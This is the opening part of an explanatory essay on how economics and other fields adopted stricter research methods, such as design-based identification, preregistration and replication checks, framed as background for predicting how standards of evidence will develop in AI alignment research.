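# How research fields adopt stricter methods, and what that predicts for AI alignment research

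## What stricter methods are, and why fields are slow to adopt them

Research fields differ in what they accept as evidence, and their standards can change. Since the 1980s, economists have come to expect any causal claim to rest on a credible research design. Many psychologists have, since about 2011, expected researchers to register their plans before seeing their data. AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is much younger, and its standards of evidence are still unsettled. The history of the older fields is one of the few guides to whether and how those standards will become stricter.

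Two parts of alignment research matter most for that question. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model, such as which internal components produce a given answer. Evaluation researchers test what a model can do and what it will do when it has the chance. Much depends on their results. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the International AI Safety Report 2026, which the UK government commissioned, recommends capability evaluations to assess dangerous behaviours.

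### Comparisons that mislead

Suppose a city finds that fires attended by more fire engines do more damage. The obvious explanation is that large fires bring out more engines and also destroy more property. Comparing fires with many engines to fires with few therefore mixes the effect of the engines with the effect of the fire's size.

Economists use the word identification for the argument that a comparison in the data reveals the claimed causal effect and not something else. The city could make that argument in several ways. It could adjust statistically for the size of each fire, which works only if it measured size well and nothing else differs between the two groups. It could send an extra engine to fires picked by lottery. Or it could look for an accident that changed how many engines were sent for reasons unrelated to the fires, such as a garage flood that kept half of one district's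 engines off the road for a month. Research is design-based when its causal claim rests on a real experiment like the lottery or a natural one like the flood, rather than mainly on a statistical model's assumptions.

### Choices made after seeing the data

A sound comparison can still mislead if the researcher tried many and reported one. In much of science a result counts as statistically significant when data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time in the absence of any real effect. A single test of a non-existent effect therefore gives a false positive one time in twenty. Someone who runs *k* independent tests of non-existent effects escapes only if every test comes out negative, which has probability 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is

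1 − 0.95^k

or 23% for 5 tests and 64% for 20.

Few researchers plan to run twenty tests, but almost every study involves decisions about which participants to exclude, which outcome to report, what to adjust for and when to stop collecting data. Choices like these are called researcher degrees of freedom when they can be made after seeing results. Five yes-or-no choices allow 32 analyses of one dataset. Because those analyses overlap, the risk of a false positive is lower than for 32 independent tests, but it can still be far above 5%. P-hacking means using these choices, knowingly or not, until a result counts as significant.

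Published results show signs of this. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a large team reanalysed 110 recent articles from leading journals. The frequency of published test statistics jumped just past the significance threshold, but the reanalyses showed no such jump. The team took the jump as strong evidence of publication bias, the preference of journals for significant results. P-hacking would produce much the same pattern, so the two are hard to tell apart from the outside.

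Preregistration is a time-stamped public record of hypotheses and an analysis plan, made before researchers see the data. If the record names one test, *k* is 1 and the false-positive rate returns to 5%. Researchers can still explore the data, but readers can see which analyses came later. Preregistration does not solve identification problems. A city that preregistered its study of fire engines would still get the cause of the damage wrong. A researcher can also p-hack a sound natural experiment. These are separate faults, and economics and psychology tightened their methods to address different ones.

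### Three ways of repeating a result

When critics say a field's results "don't replicate", they may mean any of three checks. FORRT's *Phase 1*, the plan for a community glossary of research terms, notes that some fields use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. The emerging convention for these terms appears in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), which summarises SCORE, a project in which 865 researchers checked social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018.

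| Check | Data | Analysis | SCORE result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Same | Same | 54% of 143 papers matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Same | Other reasonable analyses | Across 100 papers, 34% of reanalyses gave nearly the same estimate and 74% the same conclusion |
| Replicability | New | Same question | 49% of 164 papers held up |

The team tried to assess the reproducibility of 600 papers, but data were available for only 24% of them, so most were never tested. The SCORE teams also found that the measures were only weakly related, so a paper's success on one check is a poor guide to how it will do on the others.

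A failed replication is weaker evidence against a finding than it sounds. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the SCORE paper behind the 49% figure, found success rates from 29% to 75%, depending on which of thirteen criteria it applied. The new study may also miss a real effect, or differ from the original in a way nobody thought important. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) found that one original study and one replication, at typical sample sizes, often provide too little information to draw a conclusion. The three checks also don't settle identification, because the fire-engine correlation would reproduce exactly and replicate in many cities.

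### How rewards select for weak methods

Researchers have known about many of these faults for a long time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen complained in 1962 that studies had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of power in social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24%, with no upward trend over the period.

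In their explanation, employers reward publications, journals prefer positive results, and productive labs train more of the people who go on to run labs. Those students take the habits that raise output with them, regardless of how the habits affect accuracy. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or even acting strategically.

Two labs from their simulation illustrate the pressure. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and both labs detect 80% of true effects. The careful lab has a false-positive rate of 5% and starts a study in 62.5% of rounds. The careless lab has a false-positive rate of 20% but starts a study in 76.5% of rounds, because sloppy work is quicker. If both test only new hypotheses, then over 100 rounds the careful lab can expect about 8 positive findings, 3 of them false. The careless lab can expect about 20, 14 of them false, so a hiring committee that counts papers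 will hire from the careless lab.

Replication is a weak remedy in Smaldino and McElreath's model. They set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the value of a new publication and made half of all studies replications. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum, because some careless labs always escape detection and the luckiest of them have the most publications.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error that had stopped labs' replication rates from having any effect. The main conclusion held after they corrected the error. In the corrected version, replications make up nearly all studies for a while, because low-effort replications are easy to publish. Replication then declines as low-effort novel work becomes more rewarding.

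Smaldino and McElreath think the result holds as long as negative findings are harder to publish or lower effort raises output. But their model doesn't show how strong the pressure is in a real field, because its labs compete on publication record alone, and many hiring committees also read the papers.

### The adoption threshold

A better method can die out even when judges care about quality, if they also slightly favour work like their own. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, modelled a field in which two approaches compete. Established researchers train students in their own approach, and nobody switches later. Each student is considered for a permanent post, and one randomly chosen established researcher decides whether they get it. Those who do go on to train and judge the next generation.

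Matt Clancy gives a numerical example of the model in *How a field fixes itself*, an issue of the newsletter What's New Under the Sun. In his example, an unbiased judge would pass 50% of new-method candidates and 30% of old-method candidates, so the new method is better. But each judge favours candidates who share their method by 30%.

| Judge | New-method candidate passes | Old-method candidate passes |
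|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 50% | 30% |
| Uses the new method | 65% | 21% |
| Uses the old method | 35% | 39% |

The trouble is in the bottom row. Old-method judges are not closed-minded, and they pass more than a third of new-method candidates, but the bias is just enough to reverse the ranking. Let *s* be the share of judges who use the new method. A new-method candidate passes with probability

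0.65s + 0.35(1 − s) = 0.35 + 0.30s

and an old-method candidate with probability

0.21s + 0.39(1 − s) = 0.39 − 0.18s.

Both camps train students at the same rate, so the new method spreads only if its candidates pass more often than the other camp's. That requires 0.35 + 0.30s > 0.39 − 0.18s, or s > 0.04/0.48, which is about 8.3%.

A new method that starts with 5% of the field falls to 4.8% in the next generation, 4.6% in the one after, and below 1% by the twenty-fifth (What's New Under the Sun says below 0.1%, which appears to be a slip). If the same method starts at 10%, with no change in its quality, it grows every generation until it takes over.

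The threshold depends on how easily judges can see the new method's advantage and how biased they are. In Akerlof and Michaillat's equations, it disappears once the gap between the unbiased pass rates reaches ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the bias. With a bias of 30%, the gap must be about 23 percentage points. In Clancy's example it is only 20, so a threshold remains. If the new method's unbiased pass rate rose from 50% to 55%, or the bias fell to 20%, the method would spread from any starting point. If judges can barely tell good work from bad, the threshold rises towards half the field.

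Akerlof and Michaillat's historical cases suggest that a lack of evidence is only one reason for a small gap. Sometimes the evidence exists but plays no part in promotion. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness with patients bled later, and found 76% higher mortality in the early group. Bennett later treated 105 pneumonia patients in Edinburgh without bloodletting and lost none, whereas more than a third had died under the earlier treatment. Neither comparison would meet the standards of a modern trial, but they should have prompted more tests. Yet a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients in 1942. Doctors advanced by showing that they could carry out existing treatments, so these results did not affect who became a senior doctor.

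### Sympathetic outsiders

The new method no longer needs a threshold share of users inside the field if enough judges come from outside it. Clancy adds a 10% chance that a candidate's judge belongs to another field that has fully adopted the new method. Even when almost nobody inside the field uses it, a new-method candidate now passes with probability 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 38%, against 0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 37.2% for an old-method candidate. An outside judge has exactly the same effect as a judge inside the field who has adopted the method, so any outside share above 8.3% would be enough.

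The 10% figure is Clancy's, but the idea comes from Smaldino and O'Connor's *Interdisciplinarity can aid the spread of better methods between scientific communities* (2022). They simulated two communities of 100 researchers, one using mostly the worse method and the other mostly the better. Modest contact was often enough for the first community to adopt the better method, either through outside reviewers or through researchers who copied successful people in the second community. Copying had the larger effect. This could happen even if the second community was no less biased and no more competent than the first, as long as it already had the better method.

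Their real-world case is magnitude-based inference, a statistical technique that spread through sports science after 2006. Its inventors distributed it as a spreadsheet that people could use without understanding the method, and its high false-positive rate helped small studies get published. Statisticians objected for years while reviewers within sports science kept approving the papers. Opinion turned against the technique as statisticians reviewed for sports science journals and worked with reformers in the field, and one leading journal banned it. According to Clancy, government officials who wanted credible evaluations of their programmes played a similar role in economics.

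### What the models leave out

Akerlof and Michaillat's model begins when a new method already has some followers, and does not explain how it gained them. It also tracks averages, while in a small field a few lucky appointments or one sympathetic journal editor could push a method past 8%. The assumption that nobody retrains is too pessimistic for methods that a researcher can learn in a summer. However, replacing the single judge with a committee does not remove the trap.

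A harder problem is that judges must be able to see which method a candidate used. Smaldino and O'Connor concede that their model doesn't cover p-hacking, because a finished paper seldom shows it. They also assume at first that good methods are no slower than bad ones. When they let the worse method produce papers faster, the better method spreads less readily, and the worse one can spread instead. In every version, the modeller knows which method is better, but people in a real field may disagree about that.

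The threshold model also omits gatekeepers, such as editors, funders, employers and regulators, whose approval researchers need and who can change the rules. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, added funders to the earlier simulation of labs. When funders awarded grants by lottery among labs that met a minimum standard of rigour, false discoveries fell, even though hiring still rewarded output. Publishing negative results and improving peer review helped further. Without funding tied to rigour, those two changes improved the published literature but did less to improve how labs worked.

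Generational turnover is also slow for a field that AI tools are speeding up. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how authors and reviewers change their habits as the rewards change, when AI makes papers and superficial reviews easy to produce. Under some conditions the model has two stable states, one with exploratory research and careful review, and the other with papers written to please reviewers who barely check them. The model's numerical inputs are illustrative, so it can't show which state any actual conference is heading toward. It does imply that a temporary subsidy for careful reviewing can have permanent effects if it moves a community across the boundary between the two states, but that otherwise the improvement lasts only as long as the subsidy.

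## Economics: how design-based research spread

In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer wrote that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analysis seriously." Most empirical economists relied on regressions, which estimate how one quantity moves with another while holding other measured quantities constant. The economist has to decide what to hold constant, which years to include and whether to use logarithms. Leamer called such assumptions "whimsical", because one often seemed as good as another. He described economists fitting many models, perhaps thousands, and publishing the few they liked, which is close to what researchers now call p-hacking.

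Leamer's remedy was sensitivity analysis, in which researchers show how much a result changes when they vary their assumptions. In one version, they rerun a regression with many sets of control variables and report the full range of estimates. Leamer regarded the randomised experiment as the ideal but, as Angrist and Pischke (2010) point out in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, he didn't urge economists to run experiments or look for natural ones.

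### The death-penalty dispute

Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder. In 1975, Isaac Ehrlich had concluded from 35 years of annual U.S. data that they do. A year later the Supreme Court cited his paper in *Gregg v. Georgia*, the decision that allowed executions to resume. Critics replied that the effect depended largely on data from the 1960s, when executions fell sharply while murders rose, and that it was sensitive to adding control variables and to using logarithms. Ehrlich answered that the 1960s were informative and belonged in the sample. Leamer ran his own analysis and argued that the evidence for deterrence was fragile at best. Ehrlich later disputed this conclusion.

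Neither side spent much time on why the number of executions had changed. If the social changes that raised the murder rate in the 1960s also made courts reluctant to execute, murders and executions would move in opposite directions even if executions deterred nobody. Ehrlich knew that the murder rate could affect executions as well as the reverse, and he tried to separate the two effects with instrumental variables, a method explained below. His variables included past police spending and population size. He didn't explain why these would affect murders only by changing the number of executions, and his critics rarely pressed him on it. Angrist and Pischke say they would have remained unconvinced even if his estimate had survived every change of sample and formula.

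Sensitivity analysis can't establish that a correlation is causal. In 1997 Xavier Sala-i-Martin applied Leamer's idea on a huge scale, running some two million regressions to study why some countries' economies grow faster than others. One of the most robust predictors was the share of the population that is Confucian. The correlation held up across thousands of combinations of control variables, but that didn't help economists tell whether Confucianism causes growth.

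### LaLonde's test

*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) checked the standard methods against the results of a randomised experiment. In the mid-1970s a US programme called the National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs, usually for 9 to 18 months, to people with poor job prospects: women on welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high-school dropouts. At ten sites, its operators randomly chose which qualified applicants got a place. Only chance separated the two groups, so the difference in their later earnings estimates the programme's effect. In the year after training, men who got a place earned $886 more than men who did not, and women earned $851 more (in 1982 dollars). The estimate for men is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to $1,800.

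LaLonde then set the control group aside and compared the trainees with people from two national datasets, as an economist without a lottery would have done, using the statistical adjustments common at the time. For men, six comparison groups and seven methods gave estimates from a loss of $15,578 to a gain of $1,714. The largest loss came from a raw comparison with household heads who already earned $16,000 more than the trainees before the programme began, and no economist would have published it. But the estimates that adjusted for every available variable still ranged from a loss of $1,228 to a gain of $1,466. More elaborate models, also designed to predict who would enter the programme, came closer to the trial's result, but their estimates still covered a range of about $1,500.

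Economists guarded against this by testing each model before believing it. A training programme can't change what people earned before it started, so an adjustment that makes trainees and survey respondents comparable should show no gap between their earlier earnings. LaLonde found that inaccurate models could pass this test and accurate ones could fail it.

One comparison group consisted of women who had received welfare in 1975. Adjusting for age, schooling and race gave an estimated effect of $870, only $19 away from the trial's estimate. But the same adjustment left a gap of about $1,500 between the participants' and the comparison group's earnings before the programme, so a careful economist would have rejected the result. A narrower group included only the welfare recipients who were also out of work in 1976. The earnings gap before the programme was then only $100, which could easily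 be due to chance, and all seven methods put the effect between $2,900 and $3,150. An economist would have had good reason to report an estimate in that range, which was about $2,100 too high. Leamer's sensitivity analysis would have been falsely reassuring within this group, because the methods agreed so closely.

The result set off a long argument, which Imbens and Xu (2025) review in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. James Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that specification tests could at least rule out the worst estimates. They were right, but the tests gave no clear way to choose among the remaining estimates. Ten years later, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba compared trainees only with survey respondents who resembled them, and came close to the trial's estimate for a subset of the men whose records included an extra year of earnings.

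Imbens and Xu's reanalysis suggests that this success depended a good deal on the particular dataset. Once they limited the comparison to similar people, modern methods gave similar estimates. When the comparison group came from one national survey, those estimates also matched the trial's. When it came from the other, every method showed a loss in earnings, while the trial showed a gain of $306 for the same kind of men, though the samples were small enough that chance could explain the difference. Checks on earnings before the programme mostly failed. On LaLonde's question, they conclude that non-experimental methods can sometimes match a trial, and that economists now have better tools for judging when.

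### Four designs

If researchers can't trust statistical adjustment to make two groups comparable, they need some other reason to think the groups are comparable. Economists came to rely on four designs that can provide one.

The simplest design is the randomised trial. It relies on chance alone deciding who gets the treatment, and on people not later dropping out or switching groups in ways that undo the random assignment. In Tennessee's STAR experiment, schools randomly assigned more than 10,000 pupils to classes of different sizes from kindergarten through third grade. Some children later moved into smaller classes, and follow-up data were missing for others. Alan Krueger found in 1999 that smaller classes raised achievement even after allowing for both problems. Earlier trials of income support in Seattle, Denver and Gary had fared worse, because many participants left or misreported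 their income.

An instrumental variable is something that shifts who gets a treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. In 1991 Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used the time of year at which Americans were born to study how schooling affects earnings. Children born just after a school's entry date start school at an older age than those born just before it, but the law lets both leave at the same age, usually 16 or 17. Among those who drop out as soon as they can, the late starters therefore have up to a year less schooling. Dividing the difference in earnings between the two groups by the difference in schooling gives an estimate of the effect of a year at school. With invented numbers, if one group averages 0.1 more years of school and earns 0.8% more, a full year raises earnings by an estimated 8%.

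That calculation assumes that birth dates are as good as random and affect earnings only through schooling. It would be wrong if, for example, richer families tended to have children at certain times of year. Angrist and Krueger's estimates were close to those from ordinary regressions, which suggested that the regressions had not been badly biased. Later work, however, found bias in some of the instrumental-variable estimates.

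Regression discontinuity applies where a rule treats people differently on either side of a cutoff. Israeli schools cap classes at 40 pupils, so a year group of 41 usually becomes two small classes while a year group of 39 stays in one large class. Angrist and Victor Lavy compared schools just above and below such cutoffs and found markedly higher achievement in the smaller classes. The design assumes that pupils on the two sides are otherwise alike, which researchers can partly check. Miguel Urquiola and Eric Verhoogen studied a similar rule in Chile and found that family backgrounds also changed abruptly at the cutoff, probably because wealthier families could choose schools that had just split a class. A comparison there would have mixed the effect of class size with the effect of wealth.

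Psychologists at Northwestern University had invented this design by 1960, to study how winning recognition in a scholarship competition affected students' ambitions. It then fell out of favour in psychology, and economists revived it in the 1990s.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. LaLonde's figures for men show how it works.

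| Group | Earnings in 1975 | Earnings in 1978 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | $3,066 | $5,976 | +$2,910 |
| The trial's control group | $3,027 | $5,090 | +$2,063 |
| Men from a national survey | $13,650 | $14,846 | +$1,196 |

With the trial's own control group, the estimated effect is 2,910 − 2,063 = $847, close to the $886 from comparing 1978 earnings alone. With the survey group it is 2,910 − 1,196 = $1,714, about twice as much. The method can be used despite the $10,000 gap in starting earnings because it compares only changes in earnings. It is valid only if both groups' earnings would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

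The survey men don't meet that condition. People tend to enter training after a run of bad luck, and the average earnings of the men in this programme had fallen by half in the year before they joined. The control group's earnings rose by $2,063 without any training, so some of that loss would have reversed anyway. A difference-in-differences estimate based on the survey men includes that recovery in the programme's effect.

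The best-known study of this kind is David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 paper. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage in 1992, and they compared the change in fast-food employment there with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania. They found no sign that the higher minimum wage had reduced employment, a conclusion that remains controversial.

Researchers can make the assumption more believable by showing that the two groups moved together for years before the policy changed. In 2005 John Donohue and Justin Wolfers made a similar comparison for the death penalty by plotting homicide rates in the United States and Canada over more than half a century. The two rates rose and fell roughly in parallel, despite sharp changes in American policy. This suggests that the death penalty had little effect on murder, though normal yearly variation could hide a modest effect. The comparison also addresses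 the question that Ehrlich and his critics had left aside, because it uses an identifiable source of change in executions.

### Who drove the change

Complaints like Leamer's were not enough to change a field. In 1980 Christopher Sims similarly complained that macroeconomic models depended on identification assumptions that were hard to believe. According to Angrist and Pischke, macroeconomists did not respond by looking for better designs. Labour economists did look for them, and one advantage they had was a customer for their research.

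In 1972 Orley Ashenfelter became director of an evaluation office at the US Department of Labor. The government wanted to know whether a large job-training programme had raised participants' incomes. As Ashenfelter (2014) recalls in *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the U.S. Department of Labor*, his office linked the programme's records to Social Security data to track each trainee's earnings before and after the course. Trainees earned less than a random sample of workers both before and after training, so officials would have learned little from comparing the two groups' earnings levels. The office compared changes in earnings instead.

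Ashenfelter calls this the origin of difference-in-differences, but the logic is older. An earlier draft of *The Empirical Economist's Toolkit* (Panhans and Singleton 2017), a history of the rise of these methods in applied economics, mentions a 1915 government report that used the same logic to study Oregon's minimum wage. But Ashenfelter's office gave the method an important user. He writes that it appealed to a Washington bureaucrat because it "did not require elaborate explanation".

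It also gave unstable answers. Trainees' earnings dropped so sharply just before they enrolled that the estimate depended on which year counted as "before". Ashenfelter decided that only randomisation would solve this, and argued for it in a 1974 conference paper. He remembers the proposal as very controversial. By 1985, however, an advisory panel's recommendations had led the Labor Department to tentatively decide to use random assignment at some sites of its main training programme. LaLonde cited this as a sign that the case for randomisation was gaining acceptance.

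Ashenfelter's influence on other economists may have mattered more. He returned to Princeton, where he advised both Card and Angrist, and he and Card supervised LaLonde's thesis. He also edited the *American Economic Review* from 1985 to 2001. So one department trained many of the economists who first used these designs, an outside agency valued their work, and one of their teachers edited a leading journal. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, these advantages would help a small group past the adoption threshold.

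These economists also had data that their predecessors lacked. Ehrlich had 35 annual figures for a whole country, and a natural experiment is hard to find in so little data. In 1968 the University of Michigan began a survey that followed the incomes of individual families from year to year, and LaLonde later drew one of his comparison groups from it. Chan and Márk, in a history of the field's methods, describe labour economics as a proving ground for econometrics, partly because data on individuals became available there early.

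Cheap computing helped economists use these records. *Becoming Applied* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2014) reports that working out the cheapest adequate diet from 77 foods once took 120 person-days by hand. By the end of the century, software had made estimation routine. But computing power alone did not make research more credible. Economists had much more of it in the 1970s than before, and often used it to run more elaborate versions of the same regressions.

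Funding pressure and prestige also favored applied work. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed deep cuts to the National Science Foundation's social science spending, which gave economists another reason to show that their work was useful, though it is hard to say how much this affected their choice of methods. Backhouse and Cherrier describe a wider rise in the status of applied work after 1970. In the 1990s editors of some major journals began counting their theoretical and empirical articles in response to complaints that they published too much theory. Card won the John Bates Clark Medal, the main American prize for young economists, in 1995.

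Development economics gained its own institutional backers for design-based research. Mexico's Progresa programme offered randomly selected mothers cash for taking their children to school and to health checks. Paul Gertler, one of its evaluators, credited the trial with the spread of similar programmes to thirty countries. In 2003 economists at MIT founded what is now J-PAL, a centre that channels donors' money into randomised trials. By 2012 the editors of the World Bank's economics journal had named rigorous identification and policy relevance as their two main criteria for accepting papers.

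### Better designs or easier to sell

Angrist and Pischke argue that economics became more credible mainly because researchers looked for designs based on real or natural experiments and defended them openly, though better data and fewer technical distractions also helped. The two were active in the movement they are judging, and the historians Panhans and Singleton call Angrist and Pischke's article a victory lap. Panhans and Singleton add that these designs suited the people who paid for research, because officials could follow the argument and use the answer. They also say the designs were easier to adopt because they fitted into the statistical framework economists already knew.

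The two accounts overlap, since a comparison that an official can follow is also one that a critic can check. In the Chilean class-size study, for example, the design made it obvious what to look for. But the design that is easier to use is not always the more credible one. Ashenfelter knew by 1974 that simple difference-in-differences was unreliable for training programmes, and he preferred randomised trials. Trials need money and permission, whereas difference-in-differences needs only a policy change and records from before and after it. Difference-in-differences has since become the most widely used of these designs.

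Industrial organisation, the study of firms and markets, is a useful test of the two explanations. Researchers there typically predict a merger's effect with a mathematical model of how customers and firms behave. By 2009 only about 20 studies had directly measured what happened to prices after a merger. Several studies compared the models' predictions with measured prices for airline tickets, breakfast cereal, motor oil and syrup, and found a poor match. Yet *Technology and Big Data Are Changing Economics* (Currie, Kleven and Zwiers, 2019) found that mentions of such models kept rising in industrial organisation while they fell in labour economics. Regulators have to judge a merger before it happens, and the models give them a forecast of its effect on prices, which a study of past mergers does not.

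This favours a mixed explanation. LaLonde's result was strong evidence against the old way of evaluating programmes, and without something like it the reformers would have had a much weaker case. After that, cost and the needs of research users seem to have strongly influenced which designs spread and where.

### How far the designs have spread

Angrist and Pischke searched EconLit, a database of economics research, for four phrases such as "identification strategy" and "control group". They got 19 hits for 1970–1989 and 742 for 1990–2009. Part of that 39-fold rise must come from growth in the number of papers, so shares are more informative. Currie and colleagues searched working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of mostly prominent US-based economists. They looked at applied microeconomics, which covers areas such as labour, health and education. The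 share of papers that explicitly referred to identification rose from about 4% in 1980 to 50% in 2018. Difference-in-differences was almost absent until 1990 but appeared in nearly a quarter of papers by 2018. Regression discontinuity began to spread rapidly about ten years after difference-in-differences did.

The most recent count covers some 44,000 working papers and journal articles. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, reports the share of papers in 2024 that mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method (economists' usual term for designs built on natural experiments):

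| Field | Share of papers, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Applied microeconomics | 63% |
| Finance | 47% |
| Macroeconomics and other fields | 39% |

Finance and macroeconomics now use design-based methods about as much as applied microeconomics did in 2008–2010. Most of the growth in both fields has come from difference-in-differences, with much smaller gains for other designs, which again suggests that the design that is easiest to use spreads most widely.

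All of these figures are word counts. A paper can mention a design without using it, or use it badly, and some older studies had good designs before the vocabulary existed. Terms also change meaning between fields. A version of the same study, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2024), counted "event study" together with difference-in-differences, but in finance the term often refers to a different method. Keyword counts show that economists now feel obliged to talk about identification, but not how many of the resulting claims are correct.

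Political scientists took up the same ideas later and more unevenly. In *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 91,632 articles from 156 journals by the method each reported. Among explanatory quantitative studies, the design-based share rose from 15% in 2003 to 40% in 2023, while the share relying mainly on a statistical model's assumptions fell from 57% to 39%. The shift was strongest in leading journals and among authors at highly ranked institutions.

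Much of the growth came from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what respondents read and then compare their answers. These made up 44% of design-based papers in 2023, so the other designs accounted for only about 22% of explanatory quantitative studies. Survey experiments are easy to randomise, but they usually measure how a text changes people's stated attitudes in the short term, which is very different from measuring the effect of an actual law or election.

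The difference from economics is probably smaller than the percentages suggest. The economics counts cover prominent researchers and top journals and include any mention of a method, while the political science study includes much lower-ranked journals and classifies papers by what they did. Still, political scientists adopted the designs faster than the accompanying checks. Only 22% of design-based studies without an experiment reported a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, as LaLonde did with earnings from before the training began. Design-based papers are still cited more than model-based ones, so political scientists have a career incentive to use the designs even when they skip the checks.

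## Economics: what the change achieved and what it cost

Nobody has measured what share of economists' causal claims was right in 1980 and what share is right today. The best substitute is a check on recent work, such as *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, which reanalyzed 110 articles from 2022 and 2023, 79 of them in economics.

Independent teams could reproduce the published results about 85% of the time. The failures came from missing data or code, or from code that crashed or gave different numbers. When the teams changed the analysis, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant with the same sign (71% in economics alone). The median effect was 99% of its published size, and about 7% of reanalyses reversed the sign. Results were most fragile when a team redefined the outcome, with only 45% staying significant with the same sign. Three articles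 lost all their significant results, and hardly any kept all of them.

These figures probably make economics look more reliable than it is. Unlike most journals, the ones sampled all require authors to share data and code, and the sample leans towards studies that use public data. Most teams picked their own article from a shortlist, though few chose one because they doubted it. More experienced teams found lower robustness, so a group of only experienced teams would probably have confirmed fewer results. The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles, including mislabelled treatments and many duplicated observations.

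### Sharing rules and research design

The high reproduction rate is due less to research design than to journals that require a replication package, meaning the data and code behind an article, and to the data editors who check them before publication. In the journals that the teams drew on, the share of papers with a package rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. Where a journal appointed a data editor during that period, much of the improvement came within a year.

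In business research, little sharing happens without a rule. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, looked up 120 randomly chosen articles that *Management Science* published between 2015 and 2018. None had a replication package on the journal's server. The journal introduced a disclosure policy in 2019, and of 762 later articles that Proserpio screened as possible difference-in-differences studies, 596 had a package. A rule like this changes behaviour quickly, without waiting for a new generation of researchers. But it doesn't guarantee usable data. Of the 92 papers in three business journals that suited Proserpio's reanalysis, only 41 came with the real data needed to do it.

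The contribution of research design is harder to isolate, and much of the evidence is expert opinion. IGM's *Natural Experiments in Labor Economics and Beyond* (2021) collected the views of 80 prominent economists in the US and Europe just after David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens won the Nobel prize. Weighted by confidence, 96% agreed that the new methods had improved understanding of policy issues such as education, immigration and the minimum wage. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford wrote that the minimum-wage research had changed his mind. But several of the panellists built their reputations on these methods, so their approval is weak evidence that the resulting claims are correct.

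### Good answers to small questions

The same economists were much less comfortable with the statement that researchers pursuing credible designs often seek good answers instead of good questions. Across both panels, 59% agreed, 30% were uncertain and 11% disagreed.

Ruhm welcomed the new designs when they appeared, but worries in *Shackling the Identification Police?* (2018) that economists now value clean identification so highly that they neglect questions where it isn't possible. When Ruhm asked colleagues for examples, they named the effect of trade liberalisation on the distribution of wages, the causes of rising obesity, and the effect of climate change on farm productivity.

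US drug deaths rose from 16,849 in 1999 to 63,632 in 2016. Economists have used natural experiments to estimate the effects of particular policies, such as databases that track opioid prescriptions. Those effects are often reasonably large, but the overall rise is much larger, and no natural experiment is likely to reveal its root causes. Ruhm would combine such studies with descriptive work and ordinary regressions. Scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer by similarly combining laboratory work, animal experiments and non-randomised studies of people. Evidence from natural experiments, such as changes in tobacco taxes, came long after scientists had largely settled the question. Smoking is a favourable example, though, because its link with lung cancer is so strong that few other explanations could account for it.

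In Ruhm's model of the trade-off, the expected benefit of a study rises with the importance of its question and with confidence in its answer, and is zero if either is zero. Suppose the benefit is importance multiplied by confidence. A study that answers a question of importance 2 with 90% confidence has a benefit of 1.8, while one that answers a question of importance 10 with 50% confidence has a benefit of 5. A journal that ranks papers by confidence alone will publish the first and reject the second.

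A related objection is that an estimate may apply only to some people. Angrist and Krueger's study of birth dates and schooling measures the return to an extra year of school for people who leave as soon as the law allows. Ruhm points out that it provides little information about the return to college, which probably matters more now. Angus Deaton made this kind of objection in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010), as did James Heckman and Sergio Urzúa in *Comparing IV with Structural Models* (2010). They argued that researchers should first work out which effect would answer the policy question, but that users of instrumental variables often accept whichever effect their instrument identifies.

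Imbens replied in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010). LATE stands for local average treatment effect, the effect on people whose treatment the instrument changed. He argued that a credible estimate for some people is still worth having when the data can't support one for everybody. Angrist and Pischke added that all evidence comes from a particular time and place, and that many narrow studies can add up to broad conclusions. In the 2021 survey, Michael Greenstone called the criticism a straw man and asked whether the alternative was bad answers to good questions.

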